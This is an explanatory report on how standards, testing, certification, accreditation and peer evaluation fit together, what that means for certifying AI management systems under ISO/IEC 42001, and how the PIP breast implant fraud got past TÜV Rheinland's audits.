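# What accreditation infrastructure credible AI system certification would require

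## How standards, testing, certification and accreditation divide the work

Certification is a formal statement by an independent organisation that a product, a service, a person or another organisation meets stated requirements. Accreditation is a similar statement by an accreditation body that a particular laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a stated kind of work. In many industries, accreditation bodies also examine one another, a practice called peer evaluation. These layers are meant to let a buyer rely on a certificate without knowing anyone involved in producing it. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because companies can already obtain certificates for how they manage AI, and the EU's AI Act provides for outside assessment of certain high-risk systems.

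The common rules come from the ISO/IEC 17000 series, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. The series' vocabulary standard (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines its umbrella term, conformity assessment, as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a kettle, a set of data, a welder or a whole company. An assessment can also show that the object does not fulfil the requirements.

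Buyers need such demonstrations because they can seldom check a supplier's claims themselves. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), separates the problem of finding out whether a product deserves trust from the problem of communicating that finding to buyers in a form they can use. Solving only the communication problem may do harm, because people can trust a bad product as easily as they can distrust a good one. A certificate is a very good way to communicate a conclusion, but it omits nearly all the evidence, so it matters a great deal who reached the conclusion and how.

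### First, second and third parties

The series sorts assessors by their relation to the thing they assess. A kettle maker that tests its own kettles does first-party assessment. A department store that tests them before stocking them does second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC (2025), the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 17067 on certification schemes, also counts consumer associations and safety regulators as second-party assessors. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the kettle.

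Whether an assessment is first-party or third-party depends on who controls it. If a maker hires an outside consultant to run its internal audits, the work is still first-party because the maker directs it. The definitions don't consider who pays, so a certification body that depends on fees from kettle makers is still a third party.

The names of the resulting statements follow the same division. A first party issues a declaration. A third party issues a certificate, or an accreditation if the object is itself a conformity assessment body. Second-party statements have no special name. Sources disagree about whether a certifier must be accredited. Kuch and Kirmes, of the German accreditation body DAkkS, write in *AI Certification* that only an accredited third party may certify. The ISO/IEC definition contains no such condition, and ISO/IEC's draft lets each scheme specify whether its certification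 bodies need accreditation, peer assessment or some other qualification. The label "certified" therefore does not establish that anybody has checked the certification body. Buyers have to look that up, and in Europe they can use the lists of accredited bodies on the national accreditation bodies' websites, as European Accreditation notes.

### A kettle on its way to the shop

Suppose a company has designed a new electric kettle. A standards committee has already written the safety requirements, such as how hot the handle may get and what must happen when the kettle boils dry. ISO/IEC's draft recommends stating requirements as outcomes with limiting values and tolerances, so that different assessors apply them in the same way. Because the committee sets the requirements without seeing this particular kettle, it is harder for the maker and its assessor to settle on easier ones after seeing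 the test results.

A certification scheme supplies the rules that a standard alone does not, such as how many kettles to test, who picks them and what happens a year later. ISO/IEC 17067 covers these schemes. A scheme's owner may be a government, a trade association or a certification body itself. Loose rules fit many products but let two certification bodies do quite different amounts of work for the same certificate. Very detailed rules give consistent results but can make the scheme narrow and slow to improve.

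Next, a testing laboratory working under ISO/IEC 17025 boils a few kettles dry and reports the results, which apply only to the kettles it tested. The scheme may require only measurements, without a pass or fail verdict. An inspection body working under ISO/IEC 17020 might also visit the factory to examine the production line.

The certification body, working under ISO/IEC 17065, reviews the test report, inspection findings and design documents and decides whether they demonstrate that the kettle meets the standard. If so, it issues the certificate. The certificate can cover the whole model, not just the few kettles the laboratory tested. Whether it also covers next year's production depends on the scheme. Even then, according to ISO/IEC's draft, the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

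An accreditation body, working under ISO/IEC 17011, assesses whether the laboratory and the certification body are competent, impartial and consistent in this kind of work. It does not assess the kettle itself. Its authority may come from government, as in Europe, or from contracts, scheme owners or market acceptance. Kuch and Kirmes stress a commercial reason for accreditation. Members of the World Trade Organization can accept results from one another's accredited bodies, which saves the manufacturer from repeating tests for each country. Accreditation therefore serves both exporters and kettle users, who may want different degrees of strictness.

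Once the kettle is on sale, a market surveillance authority can check it. This public agency takes products from shops, has them examined and orders the dangerous ones off the market. The private layers cannot order a product off the market, though a certification body can withdraw its certificate. The authority can also act on kettles that no certification body has examined, which matters because certification is often optional. In the EU, a kettle maker may generally affix the CE marking based on its own declaration.

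The table sets out the standards that govern these bodies, with three that the kettle has not needed so far.

| Standard | Who works under it | What the work supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratory | Results for the items tested | Whether other units would give the same results |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Findings about the item, process or installation examined | Whatever the inspector did not examine, and later changes |
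| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certification body for products, processes and services | The product meets the scheme's requirements | Properties outside those requirements; faults in single units |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certification body for management systems | An organisation's way of working meets a management standard | Whether any given product is good or safe |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certification body for persons | A person has a defined competence | How well that person does a given job |
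| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation or verification body | A claim is plausible (validation) or true (verification) | Whether the claim stays true, and what it omits |
| ISO/IEC 17067 | Scheme owner (guidance only) | A coherent set of rules for assessment | Whether anyone follows the rules |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation body | A conformity assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in stated work | Whether a given report or certificate is right |

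Validation and verification assess claims. A body can validate the kettle maker's claim that a planned factory will halve its emissions by confirming that the claim is plausible, and it can verify the emissions figure the company reports for last year.

A single certificate can rest on several of these standards. ISO/IEC's draft describes a hypothetical certification scheme for docking services on lakes and rivers. The service must meet published standards on damage and security, and national safety rules. Inspectors visit every year, and the certificate expires after three years. Boat owners who rely on the certificate also depend on three other requirements: inspectors need personal certificates in boating safety, certification bodies need accreditation, and accreditation bodies must have signed a regional recognition agreement.

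Several of the standards are being revised. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026), a notice from an American accreditation body, describes the new editions on inspection and on the certification of persons as the first since 2012. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, from the British accreditation body, gives inspection bodies three years to gain accreditation to the new inspection standard. The revised ISO/IEC 17065 was still a final draft in autumn 2026, when DIN (2026), the German standards institute, held a public enquiry on it. Its core rules will probably remain, since JSA's *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (2026), a briefing by the Japanese Standards Association, lists only updated terms and references and one replaced clause.

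### Separations inside the certification body

IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), a worksheet that IEC schemes for electrical equipment use, reproduces the 2012 text of ISO/IEC 17065 clause by clause, including its rules on impartiality in product certification. The central rule is that anyone who reviews the evidence on a product or decides whether to certify it must have had no part in evaluating it. The same person may do both the review and the decision.

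An engineer who chose the samples, ran the tests and spent weeks corresponding with the client will find it hard to notice that the samples were the wrong ones. A fresh reader can still question the choice, but needs the full file to do so. ANAB's *Product Certification Accreditation Program*, a set of clarifications for American certification bodies, rules out relying on an earlier certificate without the evaluation behind it.

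ANAB explains that the separation between evaluation and review applies to each application separately, so an engineer may evaluate one kettle and review a colleague's work on another. Two colleagues could presumably check each other's files for years. The separation helps guard against blind spots and a single dishonest employee, but it does much less to guard against habits the whole office shares or pressure from management.

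A certification body may use tests from the client's own laboratory if it manages the testing in a way that gives confidence in the results, keeps records that justify that confidence, and takes responsibility for the testing. But a supplier's declaration alone is not enough. ANAB does not accept one in place of evaluation results, reasoning that users would mistake the declaration for certification.

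A second rule bars a certification body from consulting for its clients and from designing, making, installing, distributing or maintaining the products it certifies. If it had advised the company on the kettle's thermostat, a failed test would count against its own advice. The rule also covers the rest of the same legal entity and any entity the certification body controls. A sister company may sell advice, but its staff may not take part in the review or the decision. The people who manage the certification body or decide on certificates may not take part in the sister company's work. People who have advised on a product must also wait, often two years, before they review it.

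A certification body may still explain a requirement or a finding, though in practice explaining a fault is probably hard to separate from suggesting how to fix it. The rule on marketing is stricter. A certification body may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant, and ANAB treats even a hyperlink to a consultancy's website as a breach.

The body also has more general duties. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from ownership, shared staff and commissions for bringing in clients. It must also have a mechanism to safeguard its impartiality, typically a committee, in which no single interest predominates and the body's own personnel count as one interest. If top management ignores the committee's input, the committee may take independent action, such as informing the authorities or the accreditation body.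 The client still pays the body, which need only disclose how it finances itself and, in general terms, what it charges.

### After the certificate

A manufacturer may switch to a cheaper thermostat after its kettle has been certified. Its contract requires it to report such changes without delay, but it gains by not reporting them. Certification bodies therefore repeat some of the checks after certification, which is called surveillance. ISO/IEC 17065 requires surveillance when the manufacturer is authorised to keep placing a certification mark on its products. In other cases, the rules of the certification scheme determine whether surveillance is required.

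ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes schemes largely by what they do at this stage, and the differences are large:

- In type 1a the certification body assesses one or more samples and stops. The certificate describes the type, later production falls outside it, and the maker gains no right to a mark.
- Type 1b covers one batch, of which the body may test some or all.
- Type 2 adds periodic samples from shops. These can reveal damage in distribution, but by then the goods are already on the market.
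- Type 3 takes samples at the factory and assesses production. It can catch a serious fault before the kettles ship, and it misses whatever happens to them afterwards.
- Type 4 allows samples from either place or both, along with assessment of production.
- Type 5 can add audits of the maker's management system. The draft calls it an "often used and well-tried model".
- Type 6 applies to services and processes, with periodic audits and assessments.

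Two kettles could therefore both have genuine certificates to the same standard, even if one was certified after a single examination of a prototype and the other is subject to continuing factory checks. A buyer would have to read the scheme's rules to see the difference. More surveillance also costs more, and the draft states that the balance between cost and assurance can decide whether anyone uses a scheme.

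If surveillance finds a fault, the certification body can attach conditions to the certificate, reduce its scope, suspend it or withdraw it. The body must then correct its public information so that nothing indicates the product is still certified. When a company extends a certificate to another standard, ANAB treats the extension as generally covering only products made from that date, not units already sold.

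### Product certificates and management system certificates

The kettle's certificate is a product certificate. The company that makes the kettle may also hold a certificate to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, of which ISO (2026) launched a new edition in September. For that certificate, auditors from a body working under ISO/IEC 17021-1 examine how the company runs its processes, but they don't test the kettle. They might look at how the company sets quality objectives, handles complaints and corrects mistakes. Neither certificate can substitute for the other, because a well-run company can consistently make a poorly designed kettle, and aChaotic one can submit an excellent sample.

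ISO/IEC's draft gives an example in which different parties provide the two kinds of assurance within one contract. Company P buys a material from Company S. An outside body certifies S's quality management system, while S itself declares that the material meets the specification. Anyone who sees the certificate without reading its scope could easily miss that P has only S's word for the quality of the material.

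Management certificates are still useful because they cover things that no test of a sample can show, such as whether anyone acts on complaints. Kuch and Kirmes argue that where nobody can yet test a complex AI model directly against agreed criteria, a certified management system is the only available basis for trust, because it controls where the model operates and, to some degree, its inputs and outputs. That is a reasonable case for auditing the management, but the audit result is still not evidence about the model, and it becomes more tempting to treat it as such the weaker the tests are.

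### Where the chain can fail

Each separation guards against a particular error, and each can be in place on paper while the error occurs anyway.

A vague standard can leave a certificate meaning little, even if every later step is honest. ISO/IEC's draft permits requirements as general as "safe to use". If the standard doesn't define "safe", each certification body will decide for itself what the word means, while being paid by the client. ISO/IEC 17007, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued in February, gives guidance on writing requirements that others can assess, but a committee that cannot agree on a numerical threshold can still settle on a vague term. According to Kuch and Kirmes, AI assessors already lack agreed thresholds for acceptable bias in data or for calling a model robust.

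A test can be invalid even when the requirement is precise. The laboratory may measure the temperature of the kettle's handle perfectly after one boil, when people burn themselves after the third. Other laboratories would get the same figure because they would follow the same method. The maker may also submit kettles that it built with special care. Accreditation offers limited help because it can establish only that a laboratory carries out a method competently. If the method comes from the standard, the committee that wrote the standard was responsible for making it relevant to kitchens.

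A certification body may also be eager to please its client, which usually chooses it, pays it and can go elsewhere next time. Separating the evaluator from the decision-maker does little about this, because the same fees pay both of them. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids the body to let commercial pressure compromise its impartiality, and the committee on impartiality is meant to notice when it does. These safeguards constrain a body that wants to behave well, but with one that does not, they probably depend on somebody outside having both the information and the will to act.

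The accreditation body is the first to check the certification body's work, and it can fail by reading only paperwork. The format of the rules encourages this. The IECEx checklist, for example, has spaces beside each clause for yes, no or not applicable and for a document reference. An assessor could probably complete most of it from the certification body's own files, without learning whether its auditors would recognise a dangerous product. A better check is witnessed assessment, in which the accreditation body watches the auditors at work on a client. This costs more, and auditors who know they are being watched may take more care than usual.

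Finally, the regulator may never check the market. Forged marks, and kettles that no certification body has assessed, then circulate freely. The other layers also lose their main source of correction. The certification body sees samples and files, many of which come from the maker, and the accreditation body sees the certification body's work. A regulator that buys kettles from shops gets evidence that comes from neither the maker nor the certification body. Without such checks, a certification body with a poor record and one with a good record may look much the same from outside, and the cheaper one will tend to win the business.

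## How accreditation bodies check and recognise one another

Like a certifier, an accreditation body can be incompetent, careless or too eager to keep its clients. Accreditation bodies therefore send staff to evaluate one another. If a separate organisation checked them, it could have the same faults and would need checking too. A government department could have the final say, but a buyer in South Korea has no particular reason to trust a ministry in Brazil.

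An accreditation body keeps its recognition only while many other bodies, with different governments and clients, continue to accept its work. This mutual checking doesn't prove from first principles that any of them is competent. Its value depends on how thoroughly they examine one another and what they do when they find a fault.

### A peer evaluation from application to vote

The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), a regional association of accreditation bodies, requires a body seeking recognition to have operated fully for at least three years, which includes taking clients from first application to re-accreditation with its own staff and procedures (APAC, 2026). The body must also have accredited at least two organisations in each kind of work for which it wants recognition. It must apply at least six months before its preferred date, and the existing signatories vote on whether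 to go ahead.

A management committee then appoints a team leader, who picks the other evaluators from a list of qualified people, subject to the committee's approval. The committee must avoid sending the same leader to a body twice in a row. It should also avoid direct exchanges of favours by not sending a leader from body B to evaluate body A if a leader from A has recently evaluated B. The body under evaluation may object to the choice of leader if it gives reasons. It pays for the team's travel, and the evaluators' employers donate the staff time. Nobody earns a fee from a favourable report, but an employer may want the evaluation finished quickly because it is lending staff for free.

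The accreditation body sends its documents at least three months before the visit, unless the evaluation team's leader proposes a later date. These documents mostly show what the body intends to do. At the body's offices, the evaluators interview managers, assessors and committee members. If the committee that decides on accreditations is due to meet, they can attend.

They also go out with the body's assessors and watch them assess a laboratory or certification body. This applies the witnessed assessments described earlier one level higher. If the assessors are observing a certifier's auditors, the client may have the auditors, the assessors and the evaluation team on site at once. Witnessing matters because APAC wants the evaluation to focus on how the body judges competence. The body supplies the list of upcoming assessments and arranges the witnessing with the team, so it could probably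 steer the team towards its better assessors.

The team classes each finding as either a nonconformity, meaning that the body fails a requirement, or a comment, meaning that it meets the requirement but could do better. APAC (2025), the rulebook of the council in which each recognised body has one vote, bars the council from approving a body until that body has dealt with every nonconformity. Both the team and a separate review panel must be satisfied. The panel has at least two members, none from the team leader's organisation.

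At a face-to-face meeting, the leader usually presents the findings, the body responds, and delegates ask questions. The body's representatives then leave the room, and the council edits a draft resolution projected on a screen and votes. At least three quarters of the signatories must take part, and abstentions count as taking part. At least three quarters of the yes and no votes must be in favour. If 30 of 40 signatories take part and ten of them abstain, 15 votes in favour would carry the resolution and six against would defeat it. The same threshold seems to apply to suspending a member, in which case six votes could also block a suspension that the other 14 supported.

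Recognition lasts until the next evaluation, which must take place within four years of the last full one. The council can set a shorter interval, order a follow-up visit or ask for more information. Signatories must report significant changes, such as new senior staff or a new relationship with government, and these can bring the next evaluation forward. The second evaluation focuses on what has changed since the first and may cover only a sample of the standards the body is recognised for.

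### Regional groups and the merger of 2026

Regional groups organise most of the checking and recognition between accreditation bodies. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) lists six, covering Africa, the Asia-Pacific, the Arab region, Europe, the Americas and southern Africa. According to UKAS, the European group oversees the peer evaluation behind both UKAS's regional and its international recognition. The regional groups save accreditation bodies from having to make a very large number of separate agreements.

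For many years, the regional groups fed into two worldwide organisations. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran an arrangement for testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran one for certification, validation and verification. According to an OECD description of the ILAC arrangement, recognised regional groups carried out ILAC's evaluations and decided which accreditation bodies could be signatories.

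This makes the quality of the regional groups important, and they are evaluated too. European Accreditation is evaluated every four years, in a process similar to the one for a single accreditation body. These evaluations can lead to rule changes. The amendment table in APAC's rulebook records that evaluators from IAF and ILAC raised a nonconformity against APAC. In July 2019, APAC changed its rules so that a suspended body loses its recognition if it hasn't fixed the problems within six months.

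On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced IAF and ILAC. It runs one arrangement covering the work of both. European Accreditation counted 126 accreditation bodies as full members. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes Global ACI as the single international authority in the field. No similar organisation above it evaluates it, and its full members are the accreditation bodies themselves, so oversight is circular at this level.

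Outsiders have a limited say in the most important decisions. On the committee that ran the old certification arrangement, associations could vote on general policy, but only signatory accreditation bodies could vote on who became or remained a signatory, according to the committee's membership list (IAF, 2025).

The merger has taken time. Germany's DAkkS, a signatory to the IAF arrangement since at least 2004, does not appear to have joined the new organisation at its launch. Global ACI (2026) announced its entry on 23 September, with recognition for testing, inspection, several kinds of certification and other work, but gave no reason for the timing. German certificates probably remained recognised in the meantime, since Global ACI had promised at its launch that existing accreditations under the old arrangements would continue to count. Other bodies also completed their paperwork during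 the year. Lithuania's signature page in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026) dates from May but lists recognitions going back to 2018 and 2019.

The common mark is also late. NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026), from an Australian accreditation body, reports that Global ACI paused the mark's introduction after an April assembly in Prague to allow time for trademark registrations. Global ACI's *Newsletter* for November gives 1 May 2027 as the new target date. The old IAF and ILAC marks remain valid, and ANAB expects them to stay valid until at least 1 January 2029, according to its *The Transition to Global ACI*. Buyers will therefore see both old and new marks for a while, and they shouldn't treat the difference as meaningful.

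Global ACI (2026) has published a strategic framework for 2026 to 2028, which its general assembly approved on 26 October. The framework's priorities are confidence in accreditation, support for trade and a response to "emerging needs", which could include AI.

### Five levels of recognition

Accreditation bodies recognise one another for only some of their work. IAF's archived *Scopes* page divides recognition for certification into five levels. The table shows the levels with one example from information security and one from farming.

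| Level | What it specifies | Information security | Farm produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for the accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| 2 | The kind of work it accredits | Management system certification | Product certification |
| 3 | General rules for the certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| 4 | Extra rules for certifiers in one field | ISO/IEC 27006 | GLOBALG.A.P. General Regulations |
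| 5 | What the certified client must meet | ISO/IEC 27001 | GLOBALG.A.P. criteria for farms |

Levels 2 and 3 together make up a main scope. IAF calls certificates under the same main scope "equally reliable" because all the certifiers follow the same general rules. Levels 4 and 5 make up a sub-scope. Certificates under the same sub-scope are also "equivalent", because the clients have met the same standard. An ISO 9001 certificate and an ISO 14001 certificate can be equally reliable but not equivalent, since ISO 9001 concerns quality and ISO 14001 concerns the environment.

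The distinction between main scope and sub-scope also matters when two certificates name the same standard. IAF's July 2025 list shows that Vietnam's accreditation body, BoA, had held the main scope for management systems since 2008 but gained the sub-scope for information security only in April 2025. Before then, a foreign buyer who saw a BoA-accredited ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could rely on peer recognition of BoA's general work with certifiers. But the arrangement did not yet treat that certificate as equivalent to one from Italy, whose accreditation body had held the sub-scope since 2018. Brazil's body held sub-scopes for only two management standards, on quality and the environment. A buyer therefore has to check whether the accreditation body is recognised for the particular standard.

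### An AI certificate abroad

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, does not appear on the archived IAF list or in IAF's *Annex 1*, which gives the position at the end of 2024. The archived list has thirteen entries for management systems, including food safety, energy, anti-bribery and animal feed. Global ACI took over its predecessors' scopes, so ISO/IEC 42001 could become a sub-scope only through a new decision.

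Suppose a software company holds an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and bids for a contract in another country. If the body that accredited its certifier is recognised for management system certification, the buyer can conclude that foreign peers have examined how that body assesses certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1. This gives the buyer some assurance, because the standard's general rules cover impartiality, auditors' competence and complaint handling.

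Without a sub-scope, however, the buyer cannot conclude that the peer evaluators have looked at how the accreditation body judges competence in AI. One accreditation body might expect auditors to understand how a company tests a model for bias, while another might accept auditors with a background in information security and a short course. Both could pass their peer evaluations for management systems in general. Anyone relying on such a certificate should check Global ACI's current list for ISO/IEC 42001 and then the accreditation body's entry.

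Even with a sub-scope, the buyer would not have to accept the certificate. According to slides from ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, signatories must recognise results from organisations that other signatories have accredited. But regulators and private buyers are not signatories, and Global ACI can only encourage governments to refer to the arrangement in their laws. By contrast, government agencies themselves sign the Common Criteria arrangement for software security certificates. The Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network* says only that South Korea or the United States can accept a Swiss test report without further testing. The UKAS slogan "Accredited once, accepted everywhere" describes the arrangement's aim more accurately than what it requires.

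### Adding a standard to the list

Adding a sub-scope takes two steps. The arrangement must first endorse the standard, and each accreditation body must then gain recognition for it.

APAC's rules give a fair idea of what the members consider at the first step, although APAC wrote them mainly for larger extensions and applies them to individual sectors only case by case. A proposal can come from an accreditation body, another region, certifiers, regulators or an industry. The council asks whether there is a credible standard, preferably one produced by an international consensus process, whether enough members want to take part, and whether the new activity would dilute an existing one. A working group then looks for problems of interpretation and works out what the evaluators will need to know. The group may have to recruit and train evaluators before the council accepts applications. In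 the past, at least four accreditation bodies had to complete their evaluations before an extension could take effect.

Finding peer evaluators may be the hard part for AI. An evaluator would need to know accreditation well and understand AI well enough to notice when an assessor had accepted a weak answer from a certifier. Few people are likely to have both skills in the first years, and those who do may already work for the bodies that need evaluating.

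Under APAC's procedure, an accreditation body that already has the main scope can add a sub-scope by declaring that it has introduced the activity and met the requirements. The management committee reviews the declaration and can approve it without a visit. A full evaluation of the sub-scope, including witnessing, follows at the body's next regular evaluation, which may be almost four years away. If ISO/IEC 42001 became a sub-scope this way, certificates from two countries could be accepted as equivalent under the arrangement before any peer evaluator had watched either country's accreditation body assess an AI certifier.

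The case for this shortcut is that a body with a good record in quality and information security already knows how to choose assessors, handle disputes and withdraw an accreditation, and that a full visit for every new standard would use a lot of donated time. APAC does require an evaluation for a new main scope, but a body with two successful evaluations can apply after accrediting just one organisation in the new field. The shortcut looks safest where the new standard resembles the old ones. The management side of ISO/IEC 42001 probably resembles earlier standards, but the technical judgements about AI may not.

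### One national body or several

The EU has made accreditation a public function. Under Regulation 765/2008, each member state that offers accreditation appoints a single national accreditation body, which must not operate for profit or compete with the certifiers and laboratories it accredits or with other national accreditation bodies. A certifier must normally apply in the country where it is established. It may apply elsewhere if its own country has no accreditation body, or if that body does not cover the work or has not passed peer evaluation for it. National authorities must accept the accreditations of bodies that have passed peer evaluation. Peer evaluation therefore has legal consequences in the EU that the worldwide arrangement cannot create by itself.

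According to the regulation's preamble, accreditation bodies may not compete with one another because accreditation is the last step in the chain of control. Certifiers already compete for clients who may prefer an easy audit. If accreditation bodies also competed for certifiers, a certifier that feared a strict assessment could switch to a more lenient accreditation body, and nobody above that body would see the individual case.

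Elsewhere, several accreditation bodies can operate in the same country. The American bodies on IAF's 2025 list include A2LA and ANAB, both recognised for product certification, so an American kettle certifier has a choice. A certifier can leave an accreditation body that is slow or expensive, and a body that wants work in a new field such as AI has a reason to develop a programme early. A single national body has less reason to hurry, and a certifier that disagrees with it can only appeal. A single body may also find it harder to resist a government that wants a favoured national company to succeed.

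Peer evaluation is meant to set the same minimum standard in both systems. But accreditation bodies can meet ISO/IEC 17011 while differing a good deal in how many audits they witness, how experienced their assessors are and how quickly they suspend a certifier. The EU rule removes the commercial reason to be less rigorous, and seems a better starting point than competition for the bodies that check everyone else. Member states then have to make sure that a monopoly accreditation body stays competent.

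### Would peers be strict with one another?

An accreditation body that votes to suspend another may later need that body's vote. The pool of evaluators is small, the same people meet at assemblies, and all of them benefit when accredited certificates appear sound. Accounting firms in the United States also once relied on reviewing one another, and those reviews did not uncover the larger scandals.

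Signatories also have reasons to be strict with one another. They have promised to accept one another's accreditations, so a weak member lowers the value of everyone else's. A certifier that loses business to an undemanding foreign rival will complain to its own accreditation body, which then has a motive to raise the matter. Trading favours directly is also harder among dozens of voters than between two firms. These incentives work best when outsiders can notice a weak member. If bad certificates look like good ones, the damage is spread thinly across the whole system and nobody has much reason to object.

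APAC's rules provide for serious penalties but soften them in several ways. A body that loses its recognition also loses its membership and must normally wait two years before reapplying. APAC must announce a suspension on its website and tell the other signatories. However, if a re-evaluation is overdue, the council "may discuss" suspension, and recognition normally continues during an appeal. The appeal panel must exclude anyone who took part in the original evaluation, but the council whose decision is in dispute has the final vote on the panel's recommendation. A suspension does not necessarily affect certificates issued under the suspended body, because the council decides separately whether they remain recognised.

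The six-month limit on suspension, which APAC adopted after outside evaluators found fault with its rules, now also looks weaker. The council's rulebook still requires withdrawal if the body has not fixed the problem within six months. But under APAC's newer procedure, dated February 2026, a suspension "normally" ends within that time unless the council decides otherwise. The council may have good reasons for flexibility, such as a war or a change of government, but flexibility would also be the obvious way to spare a colleague.

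Evidence of how members behave is much harder to find than the rules. A February 2023 entry in the rulebook's amendment table mentions APAC's first appeal, so at least one body has contested a decision, but the entry doesn't identify the body or give the outcome. APAC keeps evaluation reports confidential, with limited exceptions, and its evaluators must dispose of the documents they collected within 31 days of the council's decision. Outsiders can therefore learn that a body passed, but not how many faults it had to correct first.

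A public count of suspensions and withdrawals would be a better test, if it gave reasons. APAC can suspend a member for unpaid fees and restore it without a visit once it pays, so a total without reasons would mix suspensions for unpaid fees with those for bad assessments. A low number would also be hard to interpret, since a body that corrects its faults in time is never suspended. It would be more useful to know how many serious nonconformities each evaluation found, how long the body took to correct them, and whether a later scandal involved a certifier whose assessment the peers had watched.

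## The PIP breast implant fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants and sold them worldwide. From late 2002 it filled many of them with an unapproved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and kept renewing that approval until French inspectors discovered the gel in 2010. TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, meaning that a member state had designated it to carry out assessments required by EU law. The EU's AI Act also relies on notified bodies. Courts have since been examining for more than ten years what TÜV's auditors could have noticed, so the evidence about what went wrong is unusually detailed.

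Jeanneaud (2013) reported that some 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected, while *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*, from the London barristers' chambers Crown Office Chambers, puts the number at up to 400,000, including 47,000 in the UK. About 30,000 were in France, and more than 18,000 of these had their implants removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. The French health ministry had recommended removal as a precaution because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

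### How PIP got past its audits

TÜV audited PIP's quality system and examined the design of its implants. It renewed its approval of the quality system in October 2002, the month the fraud began, and again in March 2004 and December 2007. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into class III, its highest risk class for medical devices, so PIP had to submit its design for examination. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued a design certificate on 15 March. In the file, PIP named a silicone gel from Nusil, an American supplier.

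Neither assessment involved testing the contents of the finished implants. TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced every one in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks over a longer period, from October 1997 to January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

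PIP used industrial-grade gel to save money. The gel cost a seventh as much as medical-grade silicone, according to Medical Xpress' *Breast implant victims win payout from German safety body* (2017). *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, describes a fairly simple method of concealment. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database, and employees hid the gel only when they learned that an audit was coming. An auditor who picked a delivery of the approved Nusil gel and followed it through ordering, storage and production would have found everything in order.

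But PIP did not alter its records of Nusil purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and PIP bought nothing from Nusil in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the certified implants that year. That figure may cover only part of its output, since Le Quotidien du Médecin says PIP sold nearly one million implants from 2001 to 2010, but either way production continued while purchases stopped. Auditors who visited PIP from 24 to 26 November 2004 later told criminal investigators that checking the raw material supply was one of the first steps in such an audit.

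TÜV answered that the comparison was much harder than it looks in hindsight. PIP bought many materials, including other Nusil products, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the year's production needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. This defence is reasonable for a year in which purchases were low, but much weaker for a year with none, when an auditor could have asked PIP where the gel was coming from. The court added that simply asking Nusil how much it had delivered would have confirmed that PIP was using something else.

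A certifier cannot catch a client who lies consistently if it sees only what the client shows it. PIP's lies were inconsistent, and its own records could have exposed them. To catch a more careful fraud, TÜV would have needed evidence that PIP could not prepare in advance, such as the supplier's delivery figures or an implant taken from the production line without warning.

### What the law required of the certifier

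The EU's Medical Devices Directive (93/42/EEC) required a notified body to inspect the manufacturer's premises, examine the design file and return for periodic inspections. If the manufacturer no longer met the requirements, the notified body had to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the manufacturer corrected the problem. The notified body was allowed, but not required, to visit unannounced, carry out tests during such a visit, and demand further information where it had good reason. A notified body that used these powers freely might well have lost clients.

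DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reported that TÜV Rheinland maintained its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. In a later statement, TÜV said that the regulations did not task it with tracking down fraud. But patients had little chance of knowing that TÜV had not tested the implants, because its approval allowed PIP to put the CE marking on them.

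Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's contract was with PIP alone and that its work did not serve to protect patients. It also held that regular announced visits were enough when there was no reason for suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the Directive meant.

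In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look through business records. But it had to be alert, and when faced with evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, which the court reasoned would otherwise be "a dead letter". The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the purpose of the notified body's work was to protect the people who end up with the device. National law would determine when those people could claim compensation from a careless notified body. The court held that the Directive's requirement for notified bodies to carry liability insurance did not by itself give patients a right to sue.

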